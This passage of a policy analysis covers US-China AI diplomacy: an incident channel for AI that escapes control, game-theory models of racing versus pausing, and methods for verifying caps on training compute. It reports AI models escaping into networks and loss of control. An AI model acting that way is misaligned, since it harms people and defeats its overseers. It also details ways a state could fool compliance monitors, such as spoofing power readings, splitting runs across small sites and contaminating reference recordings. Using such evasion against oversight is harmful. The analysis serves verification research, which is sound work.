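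The channel connects governments, but companies are usually the first to learn of an incident, and sometimes they learn late. Anthropic found its first three cases only by searching its old test runs. A prompt alert from Washington therefore depends on a prompt report from the company, and neither government has said whether companies must make one for this purpose. Open-weight models make reporting harder still. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. If a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese open-weight model and it does damage in the United States, Beijing may not know about the incident and may no longer regard the model as its own.

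It is also unclear what would happen after one government warned the other that its AI had escaped. The recipient would want to know which systems the model had reached and how to shut it out. Answering could reveal how the model works or which security flaws it had used, and the sender's own intelligence agencies might want to keep using those flaws. The recipient would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a state caught hacking could falsely claim that its AI had escaped.

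The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve similar problems. Their 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on their missile-warning screens, and planned missile launches towards the other's territory. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres to handle notifications. These arrangements took 24 years to develop, so gaps in a channel agreed this September are understandable. But the American and Chinese governments have so far announced less than the Americans and Soviets agreed in 1963.

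### When nobody answers

Better rules would not guarantee that either government answers a call. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two defence ministries had had a direct telephone line since 2008, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry later explained that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. Beijing considered the shooting an outrage, and taking the call would have looked like accepting it.

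This fits a pattern. Six months earlier, China had cut off several military contacts to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and it restored them only after the San Francisco summit. American officials tend to see a hotline as a tool for when relations are bad, whereas Chinese officials have repeatedly treated contact as a reward for the other country's good behaviour. If they apply this view to the AI channel, it will work well in quiet months but be cut off in a crisis over Taiwan, when an uncontrolled AI model in a military network would be most dangerous.

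The comparison is imperfect, because Austin was calling to explain what the United States had done to China's balloon. An AI warning would come from the country whose model had caused the trouble, and the other country would have a strong interest in hearing it. The greater risk may be that the first country never calls, since a government that discovers an embarrassing accident will be tempted to wait and see whether anyone notices. In the balloon case, China said publicly that the craft was a civilian airship blown off course, but only after the Pentagon had announced its presence.

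In September the two armed forces also promised a memorandum on crisis communication. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees such working-level contacts as an effort to make the current stability more durable. That stability may depend on the two leaders staying in office. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

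### The November round and Miami

There is no public sign that the two governments met their first deadline. In both lists, they promised another exchange in the AI dialogue by the end of November. As of 17 November, neither had announced a date. The Chinese readouts from Shenzhen two days later do not mention the dialogue, and as of 6 December neither government appears to have reported a round.

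The AI round was most likely delayed. The officials could have met quietly, or the leaders could count their own conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, but China does announce such meetings when it wants to. On 19 November its commerce ministry reported that the new Board of Trade, which also came out of this year's summits, had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. A delay of a few weeks would matter little, but it would be more worrying if the governments had met on time and could not agree on anything to say.

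Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami. As early as July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that Washington had cut back the G20's own agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Trade has the most pressing deadline, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January and officials still have to finish a deal to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. The leaders could use the meeting to announce the overdue dialogue round or fill in details of the channel, and the action plan they promised in Shenzhen could include a passage on AI. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, expects them to start with easier subjects such as farm trade.

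### How far the record goes

These agreements do well on only the first of the four questions for judging a promise. Presidents made them, and presidents can bind their governments, though the Lima statement was a political declaration by a president who has since left office. The nuclear pledge is plainly worded, but no outside observer can check it. The channel has no defined trigger, so nobody could yet show that either government had failed to use it. Neither state has given up anything it is known to have wanted. There has been little chance to see whether they keep these promises, and the only one with a deadline, the November round, seems to have slipped.

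The two governments have agreed in principle to warn each other of incidents, the weakest of the six forms of restraint. They have one confirmed limit on how AI is used, covering nuclear weapons, and perhaps a second covering major military action. The next step, at least for the Americans, is exchanging test methods, which Bessent expects the dialogue to cover. China did not mention testing in its public summary. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the two countries could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

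A promise about cyberattacks would be far more valuable. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed attacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The lists published a week later include nothing like this. Agreement on forbidden capabilities, pacing or a pause is even further off. Neither government has said that Trump and Xi have discussed these, and no official text from their seven meetings names a capability that AI systems must not have.

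## What each state would gain and lose by joining a pause

Neither the United States nor China has said what it would want in return for a pause. Predicting their answers requires estimating what a pause would be worth to each state, which depends on what the other does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a simple way to compare the possibilities. Each state either restrains itself or races, which makes four possible outcomes, and each outcome gets a score for each state. The scores below are invented, and only their order and the rough size of the gaps between them matter.

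### Two games

Suppose each state gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each state can either race or hold back. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise without enforcement can't fix it because each state would do better by breaking its promise. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" have this game in mind, according to *The AI Race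 Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Now suppose racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because a state that races alone might lose control of what it builds.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare.

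In the stag hunt, holding back is at least as good for the United States as racing only if the probability that China will comply, p, is at least 2/3. Holding back is worth 4 if China complies and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 4p. Racing is worth 3 if China complies and 2 otherwise, so its expected value is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, which gives p ≥ 2/3. A president who is 60% sure that China will comply should still race, even though he would prefer that both stop. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, but in the stag hunt this is true only above that level of confidence. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that each side needs enough confidence that the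 other is constrained too.

The two-thirds threshold depends on the scores given to each outcome. If a joint race is worth 1 instead of 2, the required confidence falls to one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) scores joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a joint race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Under those scores, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. The 10 is illustrative, though, and a reader who thinks a joint race would be only mildly bad will get a much higher threshold.

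### Which beliefs decide the game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when one game becomes the other. Their model has two equal states, one of which will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each state either proceeds carefully or rushes. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either state rushes, both face an expected loss c from lost control, misuse and war.

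If both states rush or both are careful, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, the careful state's chance falls to x. Rushing against a careful rival therefore raises a state's chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of being first and B is the value of being second. If that gain is larger than c, the state's loss from rushing against a careful rival, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a stag hunt.

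Suppose x is 30% and being first is worth 10 more than being second. Rushing then gains 2. A 5% chance of losing 100 in a disaster easily outweighs that gain, but a 1% chance does not. A leader who sincerely believes the fear of AI destroying humanity is a "hoax", as Trump called it in September, sets that part of c to about zero and faces a prisoner's dilemma for almost any prize.

On this formula, a bigger prize makes racing more attractive. Katzke and Futerman object that the belief in a huge prize also implies that racing is dangerous. People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. But an AI that could defeat a nuclear power could also defeat its owner if the owner lost control of it. A rival that expected such an AI would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished.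 And the few people in charge of it could seize power at home. If they are right, c grows along with A. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

The argument is strong against anyone who expects a sudden, decisive leap, but much weaker against an official who expects AI to bring a steady commercial and military edge. Such an official can believe that the edge is well worth having and the danger is moderate, and most officials in both capitals probably think this way.

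Even a state that takes extinction seriously may choose to risk it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, which would leave America either subjugated or destroyed. A government that considers losing control and a Chinese superintelligence equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%. That result depends on treating the two as equal. If a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of going out of control, refraining is better for a government that considers extinction more than about 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination. Most people would surely consider it that much worse, but strategists whose job is to prevent domination may not.

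Some models leave catastrophe out of what states gain and lose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and every state races. This result follows directly from the definition, so it fits a government that cares only about relative power but isn't evidence that actual governments think this way.

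### If the other state is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the bleakest result. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster ruins winner and loser alike. Because the disaster harms a state equally whether it or its rival causes it, that harm cancels out when the state decides whether to go first. Fear of a greater catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race, and smaller disasters don't deter states either. The summer's break-ins fit this so far, since they were followed by a warning channel but no limit, though half a year is a short time to judge by.

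Tan's argument is closer to the RAND model than Tan suggests. Tan assumes that the rival will race whatever happens. In the RAND model too, once the rival rushes, both states bear c whatever the other state does, so c doesn't affect the choice and rushing is the best reply. They differ on whether a state can still affect its rival's choice.

The cancellation also requires that a state's own restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. This is nearly true for China, because if it stopped alone, American companies would go on building the most capable models and the danger would be about the same. It is much less true for the United States. If American companies stopped alone, they would delay further advances at the frontier until Chinese companies caught up, which might take half a year or more.

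In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms in which the leader slows down whatever its rival does if the danger is great enough. They think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends all their profits. In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each loses half the difference between those rates, or 0.5. A firm that slows alone loses half of 2, or 1. If the risk of disaster is below 0.5 on the same scale, only racing is stable. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and slowing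 together are both stable, as in the stag hunt. Above 1, the leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models can establish how large the risk is.

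### When cheating does not pay

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states can keep an agreement if each is likely enough to catch the other breaking it. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and d the chance that it is caught. On average, cheating earns (1 − d)G − dL. It doesn't pay when that is zero or less, which means

d ≥ G/(G + L).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that cheats undetected gets 5 instead of 4, so G is 1. If the other state catches it and starts racing too, both get 2 instead of 4, so L is 2. The formula gives 1/3, which means that inspectors who catch one violation in three would be enough to sustain an agreement that would fail without inspections. But if a secret project would win the whole contest, for a payoff of 20, G is 16 and inspectors have to catch 89% of violations. In the stag hunt, G is negative, so a state that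 trusts the other has no reason to cheat, and inspections are useful mainly because they create that trust.

The speed of detection also matters, because d is the chance of catching a violation before it succeeds. Inspectors with a 10% chance of finding a secret project in any given month have a 72% chance over a year but only 27% over three months. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, pacing holds only if rivals learn of each other's progress soon enough. In their example, safety moves at half the top speed. If a company cheated and hid a new model for six months, it would be ahead by three months of full-speed work when its rival noticed. It would keep that lead, because the rival could then only match its speed.

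More openness can make a joint stop harder to achieve. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, each is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, and somewhat faster detection makes waiting more attractive. Faster detection can therefore make a joint stop impossible, until further improvements make it possible again. A treaty that set one date for both states to stop would reduce this problem, since neither would have to go first.

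*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) warns that information about teams' capabilities can make a disaster more likely. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The more precautions the winner skips, the higher the chance of disaster. When two teams consider losing as bad as a disaster, and skill and risk-taking matter about equally, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows how capable either one is. It rises to 67% if both know, because a team that sees a close rival behind it skips precautions. With five teams without this knowledge, it is 80%. If two teams without this knowledge consider losing only half as bad as a disaster, they take every precaution and the risk is zero.

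The 2013 model conflicts less than it appears to with Fudenberg and Koh, who favour transparency, because the two concern different kinds of information. Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and can't punish each other afterwards, so they learn only how close the race is. In a pacing agreement, each state learns whether the other is complying and can respond. Washington and Beijing already know roughly how close they are, so transparency would reveal little new about the race, and each would gain a good deal from knowing whether the other is complying.

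### The leader and the follower

The simple tables treat the two countries as equals, which they aren't. Filled in for each, the four results look something like this.

| Result | For the United States | For China |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | Gains time for safety work and gives up new models; keeps its lead if the terms freeze the gap | Avoids an American superintelligence; stays behind unless the terms let it catch up |
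| Both race | Probably stays ahead, with little room for caution | Probably stays behind, but keeps learning from American models |
| US races alone | Extends its lead and bears much of the blame for any disaster | May end up in second place for good |
| China races alone | Could lose its lead within a year | Takes the lead, if it has enough chips and ideas of its own |

As with limits on computing power, an agreement to freeze both countries at their current levels favours the United States, while one that sets a common ceiling favours China. If the choice of terms moves 1.5 points from one state to the other in the stag hunt, a freeze would be worth 5.5 to the United States and 2.5 to China. China can get 3 by racing alone, so it would sign only to cheat. A ceiling that lets China catch up would give the United States the same temptation. Terms between the two would give each state 4.

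Unequal terms are easier to accept when both states think catastrophe is more likely. Suppose that, given this fear, racing alone is worth 2 and a joint race is worth 1. A pause that left China in second place would be worth 2.5 to China if the United States complied, which is more than China could get by racing. China would accept those terms if it were at least two thirds sure that the United States would comply.

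*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the follower is harder to persuade to join a pause than the leader. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the harshest version of their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of catastrophe. Under the model's formulas, if the states are level and there is little doubt that superintelligence can be built, each would join a joint pause if it thought catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state leads, with a 73% chance of winning when both behave alike, that threshold falls to 0.4 for the leader and rises to 2.8 for the follower.

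With a still larger lead, the model produces what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, it will pause even while the follower races, provided it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as a win is good. The follower won't pause until it puts that ratio at 3.6. If both put it between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing, because it sees this as its one chance to overtake. Nobody knows what chance of winning a lead of six or seven months gives.

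The leader joins so readily in this model because the model assumes that a joint pause leaves each state's odds of eventually winning unchanged, so the leader risks nothing. American officials fear that a pause would change those odds, because Chinese companies could use the time to study the American models already on the market, and Chinese factories could make more chips. Armstrong and colleagues also give Washington a good reason to value its lead. When the teams know each other's strength, the winner can be only as careful as its lead allows. A company that is six months ahead can spend some of that time on testing, which it probably wouldn't do if it were only two weeks ahead.

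In the pacing outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader gives up its lead by stopping, or slowing to the speed of safety research, until the follower catches up. Both then advance together. The leader accepts this because the danger comes from its own models and because it expects the follower to show restraint once they are level. But if safety research is far behind, the wait is too long and the leader prefers to keep racing. An American president would probably struggle to defend such a wait to voters. A permanent freeze is about as unattractive to Beijing, and Salib expects China to refuse one.

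### Does China want to be first?

All of this assumes that both states want to build superintelligence first. If China mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and phones, second place is worth nearly as much to it as first, so B is closer to A in the RAND formula. In the earlier example, being first was worth 10 more than being second, and rushing gained 2. If being first is worth only 4 more, rushing gains 0.8, and a fairly small fear of disaster is enough to make restraint attractive.

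Decent evidence supports this view of China. The AI Plus plan sets targets for how many people and firms use AI, but none for reaching superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues also report that China may be more focused on adoption and the United States on frontier models, though they rely on two newspaper commentaries for this.

The evidence against this comes mostly from companies. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. Much of that money presumably pays for data centres that would also serve ordinary customers, so the investment is weaker evidence than the word "superintelligence" suggests. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that AGI is the company's goal. The government pays for advanced chips, and its standards committee now writes that AI has begun to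 improve itself. If the government believes this, it has to worry that whoever is ahead will stay ahead.

China's government probably puts adopting AI ahead of advancing the frontier, though several of the country's best AI companies do not. Beijing would therefore give up less than it seems by accepting a limit on only the most capable models, since factories can use existing models. But a government with little interest in the frontier may also see little danger there, and so little reason to admit foreign inspectors. It may even prefer that the Americans keep racing, because they pay to discover what works and Chinese companies then copy it.

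### Whose payoffs, and who knows them?

The people who decide for a state want different things, which Roussel and colleagues call the problem of nested games. An American president faces elections every two years, counting the midterms. A pause could hurt the stock market within months, while the disaster it prevents might have come under a successor, and nobody would know it had been prevented. Xi doesn't face elections, but he needs economic growth, and provincial leaders and companies can be slow to comply. In the RAND model, governments steer their companies. Washington showed in June that it can stop a release, but stopping research is much harder.

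The objection makes the tables more complicated, but they are still useful. Analysts can draw up a separate table for each person or group able to block or break an agreement: the president, Congress, the companies and the Politburo. A pause that is good for the United States but ruinous for its four largest AI developers will lead to lawsuits, lobbying and perhaps secret training runs. These divided interests usually make agreement harder than in the two-player models, but occasionally they help. The heads of the leading American companies fear one another as well as China, and a rule that binds them all solves the domestic part of that problem.

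Nobody can measure the payoffs. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from almost nothing to more than half, and a modeller can get either game by choosing the numbers. The tables therefore can't show that a pause is rational, but they can help show that someone who rejects one must believe that racing alone is better than joint restraint, or that the other state is too likely to cheat. People who argue about "the race" often don't say which they believe. Better safety evidence could change the first belief, and inspections could change the second.

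Uncertainty does more damage when the two governments disagree about the payoffs from racing and pausing. Suppose Washington sees a stag hunt, in which it prefers to pause if Beijing does, while Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which it prefers to race whatever Washington does. If Washington realises this, it will race too. Both governments therefore have to fear losing control of AI, and each has to believe that the other fears it. They judge this in large part from each other's public statements. When an American president calls the danger a hoax, Chinese officials have good reason to expect the United States to race, whatever he thinks in private.

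## How compliance with a limit could be checked

If the United States and China capped the size of AI training runs today, each could find most of the other's large data centres, but neither could prove what the chips inside them were doing. Engineers have designed ways to do that and tested several on real chips in 2026, but nobody has shown that any of them would work against a state determined to cheat. Verification is also getting harder because developers need fewer chips each year to train a model of a given ability, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

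Most plans for checking that each party is keeping an agreement start with chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised ones, which fill buildings and draw a lot of power. This makes them harder to hide than algorithms. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, developers would keep records proving which training run had produced those weights, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

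*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that the state is doing no other large-scale computing in known or hidden data centres.

Suppose the cap on a training run is 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it averages 40% of that rate. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Finishing a run at the cap in that time takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 45 megawatts.

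### Declaring, counting and tracking chips

Each state would begin by declaring its AI data centres and the number and type of chips in each. A declaration would not expose cheating by itself, but it would make any large unlisted site a violation, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove what it was for. The list would also reveal how much computing power each country's armed forces and intelligence agencies have, and where they keep it. Both governments could draw up lists of their large sites now.

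Outsiders can already check part of such a list from public records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites.

Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies can make the parts. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories, so inspectors would need access to those too. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Tracking would expose production volumes and customer lists,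 which companies guard closely. No international tracking system exists yet, but building one would not require new science.

Tracking comes too late for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million may be unaccounted for. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100 equivalents, would be enough for about 20 simultaneous runs at the cap. These older chips will soon be a small share of the world's supply, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They could still be enough for a hidden run, which needs a certain number of chips regardless of their share of the supply.

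### Looking for hidden sites

A 45-megawatt data centre is hard to hide from satellites because its chips give off so much heat that it needs large cooling equipment. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four sites below that. Four is a small sample, but small sites elsewhere would probably be missed too, because a one-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

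A violator could also split a training run across several sites. With ten sites of 3,200 chips each, every site would draw about 4.5 megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably. Training across distant sites is slower and harder than training at one, though newer methods need less communication between sites.

Electricity records can help inspectors find hidden data centres, whose load usually barely changes between day and night, unlike that of an office building. Cryptocurrency mines and chemical plants usually show the same pattern, so inspectors would have many false leads to follow up. They would also need the utility's cooperation. China's main grid companies belong to the state, which could alter the records of a site it wanted to hide.

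Spies and intercepted messages can locate sites hidden from cameras. The two countries already use satellites and spies against each other, so checking compliance this way exposes few new secrets. But a government that accuses its rival on the basis of secret intelligence must either show the evidence and perhaps lose the source, or ask others to believe it without proof.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if a state actively conceals it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 32,000-chip run falls within that range. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other checks. The required odds of detection depend on how much a state could gain by cheating.

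*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates checks that need the permission of the state under suspicion from those that don't, such as satellite surveillance and spying. Inspectors can enter a data centre only with that state's permission.

### Inside the data centre

On-site inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with factory records and see how the chips are wired together. They would find undeclared chips at a declared site, but they couldn't tell what the chips were running, because a chip answering customers' questions (inference) looks exactly like one training a new model. Visits could start fairly soon, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience inspecting nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's tools one at a time to see what AI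 inspectors might borrow.

A recent visit to Anthropic suggests how companies would treat inspectors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR is American and Anthropic had invited it in, so a team with Chinese members would presumably see much less.

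Instruments could monitor compliance between visits. Chips that recorded their own work, as Shavit wanted, would give the clearest evidence, but the supplier might have built in a back door and the owner might tamper with the record. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider devices outside the chip, such as network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the idea to a whole cluster by recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. Its design does not require a processor that both parties trust. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data that can later show whether the data was altered, without revealing its contents.

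A simpler device measures electric current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted activity, either answering prompts or sitting idle. A program learned the pattern of these readings and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson then hid 188 short bursts of training among the permitted activity. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted activity.

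The method failed when Kimpson contaminated the reference recording of the chip's normal behaviour. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely, without any sign that something was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while making this recording. The test also used a tiny model and hidden training that did not adapt to the detector. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart, who discussed this kind of check earlier in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), assume an opponent with the resources of a state.

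Measuring how much computing took place is harder still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tried to do it with a power meter. But the energy an operation uses varies with the numbers involved, and multiplying zeros or using low-precision arithmetic takes little energy. On an Nvidia A100, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the hidden operation that needed the least energy used 0.51. For each declared operation, a cheat could use 1.10 picojoules, claim to have used 2.19, and run two hidden operations with the difference of 1.09.

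Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because low-precision operations run faster. When they tried cheating runs, they hid work equal to as much as 41% of capacity. At the 32,000-chip site, that would be as many operations as a whole run at the cap, though in a number format poorly suited to training frontier models.

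The bound falls to 5.9% if inspectors can repeat the declared work and several other strict conditions hold. One is that they know the chip's clock speed, which no outside inspector can reliably establish today. Even a 5.9% bound would allow about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or three quarters of the number used to train GPT-4.

### Re-running samples of declared training

To prove what a declared run consisted of, the developer saves the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

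Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of a run to check it. Suppose the developer splits a 90-day run into 10,000 intervals of 13 minutes and falsifies 5% of them. If inspectors repeat 60 intervals chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The check uses 0.6% of the original computing.

Inspectors who repeat a declared training run can catch a developer who lied about it, for instance by using other data, but they cannot detect a run that the developer never declared. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so repeated training rarely matches the original exactly, and a developer could hide small changes within whatever margin the inspectors allow.

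Re-running a computation to check it exposes more confidential information than any other step, because inspectors need the code, the data and the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on small clusters that both states have secured. Ideally such a cluster would report only whether the results matched, but nobody has built one that two rival states both trust.

Early versions of the equipment exist. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot it is building that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted H100 servers with instruments that a government-funded team is trying to defeat, and the team publishes its results, including the failures. Trials on a few racks could save a lot of time by exposing problems early, though success would not prove that the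 equipment works across 32,000 chips.

### Protecting people who talk

A secret project needs chip buyers, electricians and engineers, and any of them could report it. They could also report things that no sensor picks up, such as a false set of records. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of talking in a given year. The chance that at least one of them talks that year is then 99% if 500 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that people decide independently, whereas a government would choose loyal staff and watch them.

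Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the measures that states could use soonest, since they need no new technology, but say nobody knows how well they would work. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. That would help somebody who goes to an American agency, but an engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a secret American project could still face espionage charges. A Chinese engineer who talked to Americans would run at least as great a risk. Both countries would have to make such reports legal, and limit them to the violation itself so that the programme does not become a way to hand over trade secrets.

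### Fewer chips every year

All these checks work better when a violation needs a lot of chips. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a hidden project could get the same result with far less equipment:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
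| Chips for 90 days | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Power | 45 megawatts | 7.5 megawatts | 1.3 megawatts |

The power the site needs falls by five sixths every year. After one year the site is already too small for satellites to find reliably, and after two it needs about as much power as a large hospital. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink over time. The IAEA puts it at roughly eight kilograms.

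The estimate may be too high. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. If efficiency doubled each year, the hidden run would still need 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts after two years, and satellites could probably find a site that size. But Patel and Han tested only pretraining, the first stage of training, in runs ten million times smaller than the cap.

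A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high to stop much progress. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that many used far less, according to Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The United States and China could therefore have agreed on this cap in January 2026, complied fully and still seen much of that year's progress.

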